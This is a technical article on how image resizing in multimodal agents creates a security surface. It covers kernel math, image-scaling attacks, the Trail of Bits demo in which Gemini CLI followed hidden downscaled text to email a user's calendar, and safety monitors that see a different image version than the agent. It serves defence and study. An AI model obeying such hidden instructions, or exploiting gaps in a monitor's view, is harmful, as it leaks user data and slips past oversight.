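# Image preprocessing as a security surface in multimodal agents

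## The steps an image passes through before a model sees it

Image preprocessing is what software does to a picture before a machine-learning model receives it. Programs routinely shrink, crop and re-encode images, mostly to fit the sizes a model accepts. The practice is old and usually harmless, but it became a security question with multimodal agents, AI systems that take screenshots of a computer, decide what to do next, and then click and type on their own. Such an agent acts on the processed picture, while the person responsible for the agent looks at the original. Anyone who can put a picture on the screen, for example by buying an advertisement or posting on social media, has some influence over what the agent receives.

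The *preprocessing pipeline* is every change made to an image between its capture and the model's first layer. These changes produce several versions of the same image. The *presentation view* is the image as a person sees it, usually at full size. The *model view* is the image as the model receives it. Many systems also run a separate safety check on screenshots, and the *monitor view* is the version that this check receives. It may differ from both of the other views.

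In a *visual prompt injection*, an outside attacker places instructions in an image, often as plain text, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. An *adversarial perturbation* is a set of small pixel changes, found by optimisation, that alter the model's output but look harmless to a person and contain no readable text. An *adversarial patch* confines such changes to one region of the image.

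### From the screen to a file

Take a desktop of 2560 × 1440 pixels, showing text with letters 16 pixels high.

The first step is capture, which the agent's developer usually controls. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers who let its Claude models operate a desktop, has the developer's application take every screenshot and send it to the model. OpenAI and Google divide the work in the same way for their GPT and Gemini models. A screenshot omits anything outside the captured surface. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a dropdown menu drawn by the operating system rather than by the web page. A person can see the menu, but a browser screenshot leaves it out.

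The capture library next converts the picture to red, green and blue values, normally with 256 levels each, and flattens any transparency. The loss is slight, but it constrains an attacker because rounding erases any pixel change smaller than one level. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits its attack on desktop agents to whole-number changes in pixel values.

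The developer's software then encodes the picture as a file. PNG keeps every pixel, while JPEG discards fine detail to save space. Anthropic warns in *Vision*, its general guide to sending Claude images, that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read, especially after several rounds. Claude also receives only the first frame of an animated image, so a person may watch a whole animation while the model sees one still.

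### From the file to tokens

The agent's software then shrinks the image by *downsampling*, which computes each pixel of the smaller image from some of the original pixels. The *resampling kernel* is the rule that sets how much each original pixel counts. Common kernels are nearest neighbour, bilinear, bicubic, Lanczos and area. If the developer halves the screenshot's width and height to 1280 × 720, it loses three quarters of its pixels. The 16-pixel letters shrink to 8 pixels high and will probably still be readable, but fine print that began at 8 pixels shrinks to 4 and probably won't be. Where the kernel samples fine detail too coarsely, it causes *aliasing*, the appearance of patterns that were not in the original.

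The provider may shrink the image again on its own servers. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide, the company shrinks any ordinary image above its limits unless the developer requests an error instead. It rejects oversized screenshots returned through the current computer-use tools, so the developer must shrink those. The guide gives the exact target size for every image but does not name the resampling kernel.

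Some models then work on crops of the image. A *tile* is a larger crop that the system encodes separately, often along with a shrunken copy of the whole image. Agents may also have a zoom tool that fetches one region of the screen at full resolution. The developers of the model or tool set the cropping and tiling rules, which can lose context when a cut splits a sentence or a button.

Finally, the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns pixels into numbers, divides the image into a fixed *patch grid* of small squares. Each square feeds a token, the unit in which a language model takes in its input. Claude's squares are 28 pixels on each side. The halved screenshot is 45.7 squares wide and 25.7 high, so Anthropic pads the right and bottom edges with empty pixels to reach 46 by 26, or 1,196 tokens. Each token then covers a block more than three times the height of the 8-pixel letters.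 The model's designers fixed this step before the developer started using the model, and it can lose information too. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) found in *Steal the Patch Size* that Claude 3.7 miscounted the cells of a simple coloured grid whenever the cell borders fell exactly between patches.

### What the providers document

As of November 2026, Anthropic's image limits come in two tiers. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 tokens, while all other Claude models accept up to 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. An image must satisfy both limits, and for most screenshots the token limit is the stricter one. The example screenshot at full size needs 92 × 52 patches, or 4,784 tokens, which is exactly the limit for the higher tier, so it is not resized. If it were sent as an ordinary image to an older Claude model, it would be shrunk to 1456 ×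 819.

OpenAI's documentation from October 2026 ties image resizing to a setting named *detail*. Its recent models use 32-pixel patches. For GPT-6 Astra, *original* detail keeps an image's dimensions unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels, and OpenAI rejects any image that still needs more than 30,000 patches. *High* shrinks the image to fit 2,500 patches, and *low* fits it into a 512-pixel square. GPT-6 Astra defaults to *original* if the developer doesn't choose a setting. For older models such as GPT-5.1, OpenAI instead fits the image into a 2,048-pixel square, reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels if it is longer than that, and covers the result with 512-pixel tiles.

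Google publishes image budgets in tokens. For Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, Google's *Media resolution* (October 2026) lists about 280 tokens for an image at the *low* setting, 560 at *medium*, 1,120 at *high* (the default), and 2,240 at *ultra high*, which Google recommends for computer use. It gives no pixel sizes, so a developer cannot use it to work out how large a letter will be in the model view. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a conflicting rule, 258 tokens for each 768-pixel tile, beside code for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The media-resolution table is probably the better guide because it names the model families it covers.

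Anyone who runs an open model can read and change its code. In *Image tokenization*, a Google representative explained in reply to a question from Marbuel that the encoder in Google's open Gemma family has a fixed input of 896 × 896 pixels. To limit the damage to wide or detailed images, Gemma can also cut them into windows, which Google calls Pan and Scan. Alibaba's Qwen family, by contrast, takes images of varying size. Another developer's image code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, draws partly on Qwen3-VL's published utilities. That code's resizing function takes a minimum pixel count and a size factor of 28 as adjustable inputs.

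The table applies these rules to the example screenshot, assuming that the developer sends it at full size as an ordinary image.

| Model | Setting | Screenshot becomes | 16-pixel letter becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | default | 2560 × 1440 | 16 pixels |
| Earlier Claude models | default | 1456 × 819 | about 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | original or auto | 2560 × 1440 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | high | roughly 2100 × 1180 | about 13 |
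| GPT-6 Astra | low | 512 × 288 | about 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | high or auto | 1365 × 768, in six tiles | about 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 and 4 | ultra high | about 2,240 tokens | not documented |
| Gemma, without extra windows | fixed | 896 × 896 | about 10, and squeezed sideways |

The newest Claude and GPT models can therefore receive an ordinary desktop screenshot at full size. When a screenshot is still shrunk, the cause is increasingly a choice made by the developer or built into a finished product. As of May 2026, for instance, Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code reduced a 3456 × 2234 MacBook Pro screenshot to roughly 1372 × 887 and gave the user no setting to change that.

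### Three ways preprocessing matters for security

In an *image-scaling attack*, someone builds an image that shows different content after downsampling. This works because the downsampling kernel may give great weight to a few of the original pixels and little or none to the rest, so an attacker who controls the heavily weighted pixels controls much of the downsampled image. A person who approves the original has not seen the version the model receives, so even careful inspection of the original may not reveal the attack.

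Content can also survive preprocessing. Ordinary text does so if it is large enough. An adversarial perturbation is more fragile, because shrinking averages neighbouring pixels and may wash out the careful differences between them, so attackers plan for the shrinking in advance. Aichberger and colleagues wrote the model view of a desktop agent as

*q*( *l*(*s*, *m*) + *δ* )

where *s* is the screenshot, *m* is a set of numbered boxes marking the buttons and other elements, *l* lays those boxes over the screenshot, *δ* is the perturbation and *q* is the resizing. The attacker can change pixels only within one region of the original, and each only by a small amount. Since the real resizing step may not allow the calculus that the optimisation needs, they swapped in an approximation that does, and searched for a *δ* that still works once *q* has acted on it. A broader technique, *expectation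 over transformation*, optimises a perturbation across many random image changes so that it survives them. Researchers report the outcome as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that meet a study's own definition of success. Definitions differ between studies, so rates from two papers often can't be compared directly.

An attacker can plan this way more easily if they know the resizing rule, but keeping the rule secret offers little protection. Hu and colleagues worked out patch sizes and resizing behaviour for GPT and Claude models just by sending images and reading the answers. They varied the cell size of a coloured grid and looked for regular drops in counting accuracy, which reveal the spacing of the hidden patch grid. They describe such settings as private information, but by late 2026 that was only partly true because Anthropic and OpenAI published much of it.

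The remaining problem arises when two components receive different versions of one image. The agents that Aichberger and colleagues studied use a screen parser to find the buttons and draw the numbered boxes. The parser works on the full screenshot, while the model gets a resized copy with the boxes on top. Their attack has to change the model's output without changing the parser's. A safety monitor can also receive a different version of the image than the model does. Anthropic runs classifiers that scan screenshots from its computer-use tools for prompt injections, but its guide does not give the size of the images they receive. Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduced a Google page from June 2026 that lists a similar opt-in scan for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A monitor that gets a smaller copy than the agent does may miss small text that the agent can read, and one that gets a larger copy may miss content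 that appears only in the agent's smaller copy.

### Why teams shrink screenshots, and why reviews overlook it

The most obvious reason to shrink images is cost. At the November 2026 price of Claude Opus 5.5, $4 per million input tokens, a thousand screenshots of 2560 × 1440 cost about $19. Halving their width and height brings that to just under $5. An agent may take dozens of screenshots in one task and include the earlier ones in each new request. Smaller images also reduce delay.

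Developers also shrink screenshots to improve click accuracy. In its May 2026 advice for the Claude 4.6 models and Opus 4.7, Anthropic ranked shrinking screenshots before sending them as the most effective single fix for misplaced clicks. If the provider shrinks the image unannounced, the model gives a button's position in the small image, and the developer's software clicks at that position on the large screen. Shrinking also removes detail. A 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840 × 2160 display becomes roughly 5 pixels in a 1280 × 720 copy, and Anthropic advised against going below 960 × 540. OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends *original* detail for screenshots, also to improve click accuracy. Both recommendations keep the model and the developer's software working in the same pixel coordinates.

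The documentation suggests, but does not establish, why security reviews would overlook these settings. Providers present resizing mainly as a question of cost and click accuracy, in guides that a security reviewer has little reason to open. Anthropic tested several common resizing algorithms, found identical results, and told developers to use whichever was convenient. That advice is sound for clicking, but an image-scaling attack depends almost entirely on the resizing kernel, and a team following the advice would have no reason to record which one it used.

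The developer chooses the first resize and the provider chooses any second one, so the image a model receives can change even when nobody has edited the image code. With *detail* left on *auto*, OpenAI's rules reduce the example screenshot to 2048 × 1152 for GPT-5.4 but leave it at full size for GPT-5.5. If a team tested its agent against malicious images on GPT-5.4 and then upgraded to GPT-5.5, the new model would receive such screenshots at a size the team had never tested.

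## How shrinking an image can reveal a hidden one

A digital image is a grid of samples. MIT CSAIL's *Resampling*, a chapter from a book on computational photography, describes each sample as a point measurement of a continuous scene. Shrinking the image puts the same scene on a coarser grid. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between black and white, and the software keeps every fourth one. The pixels it keeps are all the same colour, so the row comes out solid black or solid white. This distortion is called aliasing. Under the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, a basic result in signal processing, avoiding it requires at least two samples for each repetition of the finest pattern.

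An image-scaling attack causes aliasing on purpose, by placing a second picture on exactly the pixels that the kernel reads.

### Which pixels count

When software shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height, each new pixel replaces a 4 × 4 block of 16 original pixels. Nearest neighbour copies one of the 16. Plain bilinear averages a 2 × 2 group, so it uses 4. Plain bicubic uses all 16 but weights them very unequally. When the image shrinks to an eighth of its width and height, each block holds 64 pixels, but the three methods still use only 1, 4 and 16 of them.

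Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, turned this count into a general bound. If *β* is the factor by which each side shrinks and *σ* is the kernel's width in original pixels, then the share *r* of pixels that the software reads obeys

*r* ≤ *σ*² / *β*²

If the right-hand side exceeds 1, neighbouring kernels overlap and read some pixels more than once. An attacker usually can't choose *σ* but can often raise *β* by starting from a larger picture. Doubling *β* cuts the bound to a quarter.

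A small example shows how much control this gives. Take one 4 × 4 block from a pale grey picture where every pixel has the value 200, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The attacker wants this block to shrink to a dark pixel of value 40, and the software uses plain bilinear. With the usual alignment, the sampling point falls in the middle of the block and the four pixels around it count for a quarter each. The attacker changes only those four:

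| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Row 2 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Row 3 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Row 4 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The output is exactly 40, although three quarters of the block is still pale. Repeating this for every block, each with its own target value, makes a complete second picture appear in the small copy.

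Averaging the same 16 pixels equally would give (12 × 200 + 4 × 40) / 16 = 160, which is still fairly pale. To lower the average to 40, the attacker would have to darken all 16 pixels to 40, or turn 12 of them black and set a 13th to 40, and either change would leave little of the original block.

Bicubic scaling reads 16 pixels per block, but it is less safe than that number suggests. In one common version, the weights along each side of the block are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16, so the four middle pixels have a combined weight of about 1.27 and the other twelve have about −0.27. An attacker can produce an output of 40 by setting the middle four to roughly 74, a smaller change than bilinear requires. Even when a kernel reads every pixel, an attacker can control the output if a few pixels carry nearly all the weight.

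### Why the optimisation is easy

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, showed how to build such images automatically. The attacker has a source image *S*, which people should see, and a smaller target image *T*, which the model should receive. The task is to find the smallest change *D* that makes the shrunken picture close to the target:

minimise ‖*D*‖² subject to |scale(*S* + *D*) − *T*| ≤ *ε* at every pixel of the small image

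Here ‖*D*‖² is the sum of the squared pixel changes and *ε* is a small tolerance. The values in *S* + *D* must also stay between 0 and 255.

The problem is easy because ordinary scaling is linear: each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels, with weights that depend on the image sizes and the kernel, not on the pixel values. Xiao and colleagues could therefore write scaling as two matrix multiplications, scale(*X*) = *L* · *X* · *R*, where *L* combines rows and *R* combines columns. For example, when the imaging library Pillow halves a row of four pixels with its bilinear kernel, the first output pixel is 3/7 of the first pixel plus 3/7 of the second plus 1/7 of the third.

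A sum of squares has a single lowest point, like a bowl, and linear constraints don't create any false ones. This makes the problem a convex quadratic programme, which standard solvers reliably solve. Shrinking the image fourfold in both width and height also leaves the attacker plenty of freedom, with 16 adjustable values for every output value that has to be right. Xiao and colleagues sped up the calculation by solving for one column at a time and then one row at a time, which made the result slightly less precise. An adversarial perturbation is harder to find because the optimisation has to work through a neural network, which is far from linear. For the scaling attack, the attacker has to know only the kernel and the output size, and nothing about the model.

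For a single output pixel, the smallest possible sum of squared changes to the input pixels is (*t* − *s*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* are the kernel's weights, *s* is the current output and *t* is the desired output. This ignores the limits at 0 and 255 and any overlap between kernels. The table gives this minimum relative to nearest neighbour, again with the sampling point in the middle of the block for bilinear and bicubic.

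| Kernel | Pixels read at fourfold | Pixels read at eightfold | Least squared change at fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 of 16 | 1 of 64 | 1 |
| Plain bilinear | 4 of 16 | 4 of 64 | 4 |
| Plain bicubic | 16 of 16, unequally | 16 of 64 | about 2.4 |
| Area | 16 of 16, equally | 64 of 64 | 16 |

At an eightfold reduction, an attacker must change 64 source pixels to control each output pixel under area averaging, while the numbers for the other three kernels stay the same. Those three therefore become easier to exploit as the reduction grows, because the attacker can scatter the same amount of change among four times as many untouched pixels.

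### The early attacks on image classifiers

The first targets were image classifiers, programs that label pictures, for example as "sheep". Most accepted only one small size, often 224 × 224 pixels, so nearly every picture had to be shrunk first. Xiao and colleagues hid a wolf in a 672 × 224 picture of a sheep, and their attack worked against the default scaling methods of three machine-learning frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch.

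Xiao and colleagues then tried four commercial services, from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, without knowing how any of them resized images. The number of plausible set-ups was small enough to test, and 150 pictures covered 600 combinations of size, library and kernel in a few minutes. They then hid a sheep in each of 935 photographs of other things. The Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent services gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top label for every one, and Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with confidence above 0.9. The researchers reported the problem to all four companies, and by publication Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent had confirmed it and were working on fixes.

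The attack works only when the source image is much larger than the target, and a dark target inside a white source leaves visible dots. Cropping or filtering the image before scaling disrupts the pattern, unless the attacker knows about that step and allows for it.

Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, measured how closely the trick depends on the output size. He hid small pictures in 1,000 images of 2000 × 2000 pixels so that they would appear at 299 × 299, the input size of the classifier Inception V3. With TensorFlow's default scaling, Inception named the hidden picture correctly 86.6% of the time, about as often as it named ordinary pictures. A second classifier, VGG16, shrinks images to 224 × 224 and almost never recognised the hidden picture, but the stray pixels cut its accuracy on the visible picture from 71.3% to 34.3%. An attacker who targets the wrong size may therefore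 still cause errors, but can't choose what the model sees.

*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) used the method to hide manipulation in training pictures from a person checking the full-size files. All of these were laboratory demonstrations, and Xiao and colleagues had no evidence that anyone was poisoning public datasets this way.

### Averaging over every pixel

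According to Quiring and colleagues, an ideal scaling method would read every pixel and weight them all equally. Area averaging does this, using a kernel exactly as wide as the block it replaces, however large the reduction. This leaves no unused pixels in which to hide a pattern.

Anti-aliasing largely protects against hidden images by widening an ordinary kernel in proportion to the reduction. For a fourfold reduction, Pillow's bilinear kernel spans eight original pixels along each axis instead of two. The weights are still unequal, but neighbouring kernels now overlap. Changing an original pixel to control one output pixel therefore also affects the next, and the attacker has to compensate with further changes.

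Quiring and colleagues tested this with the VGG19 classifier on 600 source images, reduced by factors of two to ten. They also showed attack images to 36 people and asked what they could see. Participants did not notice most attacks against OpenCV and TensorFlow, two libraries with narrow kernels, once the reduction exceeded fivefold. The attack usually still produced the target against Pillow's bilinear and bicubic kernels, succeeding 87% of the time with bilinear, but participants noticed it every time.

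Lohn's measurements agree. When he switched on anti-aliasing in TensorFlow, Inception's recognition of the hidden pictures fell from 86.6% to 0.3%, and it named the visible picture correctly 82.1% of the time. Anti-aliasing lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points and could make scaling large images orders of magnitude slower. However, Lohn's attack did not try to get around the anti-aliasing, so his result provides little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who did.

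Quiring and colleagues tried to break the defences they recommended. Against Pillow, they let the attack change two pixels freely and all the others by at most 10 levels, to keep the result inconspicuous. It failed on all 120 image pairs with the bilinear kernel and succeeded on one with the bicubic kernel, where the hidden picture was plainly visible.

Quiring and colleagues wrote two new attacks against area averaging. One spread small changes across each block of averaged pixels, and the other set as few pixels as possible to black or white. Both produced the target image in every case but largely overwrote the source image. The researchers measured this damage by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a similarity score in decibels, counting anything above 25 as a strong match and anything below 15 as a failed attack. The two attacks averaged 8.6 and 6.7.

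They then gave the attacker the best source picture for each target, and the averages rose to 16 and 12. The 16 is above their own cut-off for failure, so their conclusion that area averaging held up rests on looking at the pictures, in which the target was always visible.

With these defences, an attacker can still control the small image, but the large image has to look like it. This protects a system in which a person sees the large image and would object to what it shows. It does much less to protect an agent that browses unattended, because the attacker doesn't need to hide anything if nobody looks at the large image.

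### Repairing the pixels that matter

Area averaging also leaves traces of the attack. In the worked example it turned a block that should have been 200 into 160, and Quiring and colleagues found that such traces sometimes led the classifier to a wrong label, though no longer the attacker's. Their second defence repairs the image before scaling it. The software works out which pixels the kernel will read and looks at a window around each one, twice as wide and twice as high as the block. It then replaces the suspect pixel with the median of the pixels in the window that the kernel does not read. In the example these are all 200, so the block correctly shrinks to 200. A faster version picks one of these pixels at random instead of computing the median.

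Both filters stopped every ordinary attack in the tests. The median filter recovered the original label for at least 99.6% of attack images and preserved it for at least 98.9% of unmodified ones. For the random filter, both rates were between 88% and 98%. Each filter took roughly a tenth of the time VGG19 took to process an image.

An attacker who knows about the median filter has to change about half the pixels in a typical window to defeat it. When Quiring and colleagues built this attack, the filter resisted it well until they allowed changes to about 40% of the pixels in each window. Changing 20% already left clear traces, and in a further user study people identified the hidden picture in the vast majority of cases. Defeating the random filter required even more changes.

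Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, found a weakness in the median filter by using the scaling step to hide a small adversarial perturbation instead of a whole picture. To plant an unrelated picture, the attacker has to move each median a long way and rewrite every pixel whose value lies in between. A small perturbation needs only a slight shift, so the attacker has few pixels to rewrite.

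Gao and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, an older classifier, with an existing method that uses only the model's final label. With 10,000 queries and a fixed limit on visible change, the attack succeeded on 33.0% of images without exploiting scaling and on 74.0% when it exploited OpenCV's bilinear kernel. With the median filter in place, it still succeeded on 39.2%, so the filter removed most but not all of the advantage gained from scaling. The random filter removed all of that advantage, and they could not find a way around it. Averaged over many random picks, the random filter gives every pixel in the window equal weight, much as area averaging does.

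The set-up favoured the attacker because the images shrank by a factor of three in each dimension. Quiring and colleagues had found that at odd whole-number ratios, OpenCV's sampling point lands exactly on a pixel, so the bilinear and bicubic kernels give neighbouring pixels zero weight. Both then behave like nearest neighbour, so Gao and colleagues were attacking a kernel that used only one pixel in nine.

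Photographs may need separate treatment. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) planted the pattern in a camera's raw sensor data, so that it emerged only after the camera's processing and the later scaling. The paper concluded that average and median filtering were not necessarily reliable in this setting. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) argued for separate detection methods because prevention of any kind leaves the defender unaware that somebody tried an attack.

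### What the common libraries do by default

Most developers never choose a kernel, so the library's default decides how exposed they are.

Two changes made Pillow safer. Its bilinear and bicubic kernels used to read a fixed 2 × 2 or 4 × 4 pixels, but according to Pillow's *2.7.0* release notes, they now widen as the reduction increases. Nearest neighbour remained the default for resizing until bicubic replaced it in January 2020, according to Pillow's *7.0.0 (2020-01-02)* release notes. Lohn says Pillow resists the attack because it shrinks images in several stages, but according to the 2.7.0 notes, the wider kernels made that old workaround unnecessary.

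PyTorch's image library, torchvision, used to anti-alias Pillow images but not tensors, the number arrays that neural networks use. Since version 0.17, it has anti-aliased both by default, according to PyTorch's *Resize* page. OpenCV's resize function still defaults to plain bilinear and has no anti-aliasing switch, although OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations* recommends the area method for shrinking because the result looks better. Lohn found that TensorFlow defaulted to plain bilinear without anti-aliasing in October 2020, so a team that uses TensorFlow should check the setting in its own version.

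| Library | Default for shrinking | Pixels read at fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow 7.0 and later | bicubic, widened | all |
| PyTorch (torchvision 0.17 and later) | bilinear, anti-aliased | all |
| OpenCV | plain bilinear | 4 of 16 |
| TensorFlow, as of October 2020 | plain bilinear | 4 of 16 |

According to the 7.0.0 notes, Pillow still always uses nearest neighbour for pictures in its "P" (palette colour) and "1" (pure black and white) modes. Converting such a picture to full colour before resizing avoids this. PyTorch's anti-aliasing also has no effect if the developer selects nearest neighbour.

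The size of the reduction matters as much as the library. Halving a 2560 × 1440 screenshot to 1280 × 720 with plain bilinear interpolation averages each 2 × 2 block equally, which is the same as area averaging, so only nearest neighbour would leave pixels unread. When the same screenshot is shrunk fivefold to 512 × 288, plain bilinear reads at most 4 of every 25 pixels, and in OpenCV it reads only one because five is odd.

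## Hidden instructions in AI assistants and web agents

The classifiers that researchers attacked in 2019 and 2020 could only return a label, so a hidden picture could at most cause a wrong label. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, can also read words in a picture. It may follow those words as though the user had typed them, and if its developer has connected it to email or a calendar, it can act on them. An image-scaling attack can therefore deliver a visual prompt injection that the user never sees.

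Text is also easier to hide than a picture of a wolf, because it needs only two tones and letters large enough to read. The attacker can write whatever instruction suits the agent's tools.

### The calendar leak

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, an August 2025 blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, showed the attack working on commercial products. The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line program for Gemini. The researchers connected it to Zapier, which links thousands of apps, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give models access to outside tools.

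The user uploads an image that looks harmless. Gemini receives a smaller copy in which hidden text appears, but the user cannot see this copy because Gemini CLI shows no preview. Gemini follows the hidden text and uses Zapier to take data from the user's Google Calendar and email it to the attacker. Nobody has to approve these actions because the Zapier connection's *trust* setting is on.

The *trust* setting matters as much as the image. Trail of Bits describes it as part of the Zapier server's default configuration. According to the Gemini CLI documentation, the program's own default is off, and turning the setting on skips every confirmation for that server's tools. With it off, the user can approve a single call, cancel it, or always allow the tool or the whole server. A user who chooses the last option to avoid interruptions is about as exposed as one who turned *trust* on.

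Trail of Bits also got image-scaling attacks to work on Gemini's web interface, Gemini's API (through a separate command-line program), Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (Google's workbench for developers), and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image next to the model's answer, so a developer who checked the image there would not have seen the downscaled version that the model received.

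The post shows that the attack was possible on these products in 2025, but it doesn't report success rates, the number of attempts or the model versions.

### Identifying the resizer

An image built for one kernel usually fails on another, and libraries implement the same kernel differently. Trail of Bits therefore had to work out how each product resized images before attacking it, a process the firm calls fingerprinting. It used test images of checkerboards, concentric circles, bands and slanted edges. Each kernel leaves its own traces on such patterns, such as blurring, false ripples, or bright and dark halos along an edge. These traces were usually enough to identify both the algorithm and the implementation. Xiao and colleagues had also worked out the resizing rules of commercial services by trial.

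Trail of Bits released Anamorpher, an open-source image-building tool that supports nearest neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. The tool adapts the least-squares method of Xiao and colleagues to text. It starts with a picture that has large dark areas and brightens selected pixels there, so that when the picture is scaled down, the background turns red while the letters stay black. The method works best on bicubic scaling, but also on some versions of bilinear. The changes are visible up close, and a demonstration by one of the tool's authors, described in the abstract AI Tinkerers' *Anamorpher*, includes zooming into the finished image to show the altered pixels.

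### Google's response and the advice to developers

Trail of Bits' account does not mention a reply from Google or a later retest. Two months earlier, Google had described its general approach to malicious instructions in outside material, such as emails, documents and calendar invitations, in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). The security blog post lists deleting a calendar event as an example of a risky action that may trigger a request for confirmation. The Gemini CLI demonstration succeeded with that kind of check switched off.

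Zapier's instructions have since changed. An undated version connects Gemini CLI with a command that doesn't set *trust*, so the program's default would apply and tool calls would need approval. By 23 October 2026, the web page covered Antigravity, a newer Google agent product, instead of Gemini CLI. Neither version mentions image scaling, and changing the approval setting would not affect how images are resized. It is unclear whether the 2025 attacks still work on any of the products.

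Trail of Bits recommends first that developers avoid shrinking images at all and limit the dimensions of uploads instead. If a product must transform an image, it should show the user the version the model receives, including in command-line and programming tools. The firm considers the strongest defence to be a design that prevents text inside an image from starting a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. The abstract of a later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), adds the "action selector" pattern, in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of permitted actions. The talk also treats audio processing and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots, as other places where preprocessing might create an injection.

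Previews suit a chat assistant, where the user uploads one picture and can glance at the result, but they do little for an agent that takes dozens of screenshots while its user is away. Upload limits don't cover those screenshots either, because they are not uploads, and the developer may still shrink them. Confirmation covers more cases because it doesn't depend on how the instruction got into the image, so it works equally well against plain visible text. However, people tire of it and switch it off.

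Trail of Bits also advises against searching for the least vulnerable kernel, because image-scaling attacks are not limited to the three common kernels. This advice seems too dismissive for cases where a person looks at the large image, since Quiring and colleagues' tests of area averaging showed a real gain there. But it is right for a different kind of image, discussed below, which works even against a good kernel.

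### An adaptive attack with unclear results

Anamorpher calculates its image once, from a known kernel. Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, proposed learning from the model's answers instead. Their program adds a small random change to an image, shrinks it, sends it to the model, scores the answer and adjusts the change before trying again. The score is

*R* = *w*₁ *s* − *w*₂ *d* − *w*₃ (1 − *c*)

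where *s* is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise, *d* is the visual distance from the original image, *c* is the model's confidence, and the weights *w* set the balance between them. One version of the program accepts a change only if it raises the score (hill climbing). The other combines and mutates a population of candidates (a genetic algorithm).

According to the abstract, the attack succeeded 84.5% of the time, against 32.1% for static attacks, but the body of the paper doesn't support that comparison. It reports 87 successes in 100 trials for hill climbing and 91 in 100 for the genetic algorithm, and it never describes a static baseline, so readers can't judge how strong that baseline was. The body also has no result to match the abstract's claim that the attack cut decision accuracy by more than 45% in multi-step tasks.

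All the trials used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 20 images. The paper defines success loosely, counting an attack as successful if the model follows the injected prompt or if the attack meets some other "adversarial goal". The paper also reports how often the changes caused unintended classifications or responses, and those rates are again 87% and 91%. The successes may therefore include cases where the model described a noisy picture wrongly but didn't follow a hidden instruction.

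The method as described seems unable to write an instruction, because the search starts from random noise on images that may be more than 4,000 pixels wide, and the score does not reward particular words in the downscaled copy. Success rates were also similar for nearest neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, at 86% to 92%. Zeeshan and Satti take this as a sign that the attack generalises, but it fits at least as well with ordinary noise confusing the model, since the success rate of an attack that exploits the scaling kernel should vary between kernels.

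Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Hill climbing took an average of 23.4 rounds but only 12.47 model calls per trial, although every round needs an answer from the model. At the stated 26 seconds per call, those calls would take over five minutes, yet the reported average time is about two minutes.

Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible but did not test them on human viewers. Their average distance for hill climbing, 0.0847, converts to a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 21 decibels, below the 25 decibels that Quiring and colleagues required for a strong match. Feedback from a model may well improve scaling attacks, but *Chameleon* gives little reason to believe the improvement is as large as it reports.

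### Letters made of light and shade

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (November 2026), Zhao, Ji and colleagues hid instructions in a different way and tested them much more carefully. They used an image generator to make busy scenes, such as woven baskets, dense forest or peeling metal, in which broad areas of light and shade spell out a short phrase. The texture distracts from the letters at 512 × 512 pixels, but shrinking the image to 64 × 64 removes the texture and leaves the letters.

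The generator takes a description of the scene and a black-and-white picture of the text. The researchers improved it in rounds. They generated 5,000 candidates, shrank each one, and tested whether an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, could recover the phrase at each size. They kept the images whose text Qwen recovered only at the small size and trained the generator further on those. The share of candidates that passed rose from 29.52% to 65.38% over three pools. During training, they added slight random noise to the images because without it the generator tended to place the letters in smooth areas where they stood out at full size.

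For the test, they combined 30 phrases with 10 scenes to make 300 images, and fixed all of them before showing any to the target models. Each target was asked to describe the image and report any text. A separate model, Gemini 3 Pro, then compared the description with the hidden phrase without seeing the picture. If *b*₅₁₂ and *b*₆₄ are 1 when the target recovers the phrase at that size and 0 when it does not, the attack success rate over *N* images is

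(1/*N*) × the number of images with *b*₅₁₂ = 0 and *b*₆₄ = 1

An image whose text the model could already read at full size therefore counts as a failure. The same 300 images, shrunk less severely, gave much lower rates:

| Size after shrinking | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus | Gemini 3 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 60.33% | 57.67% | 62.67% | 54.33% | 58.75% |
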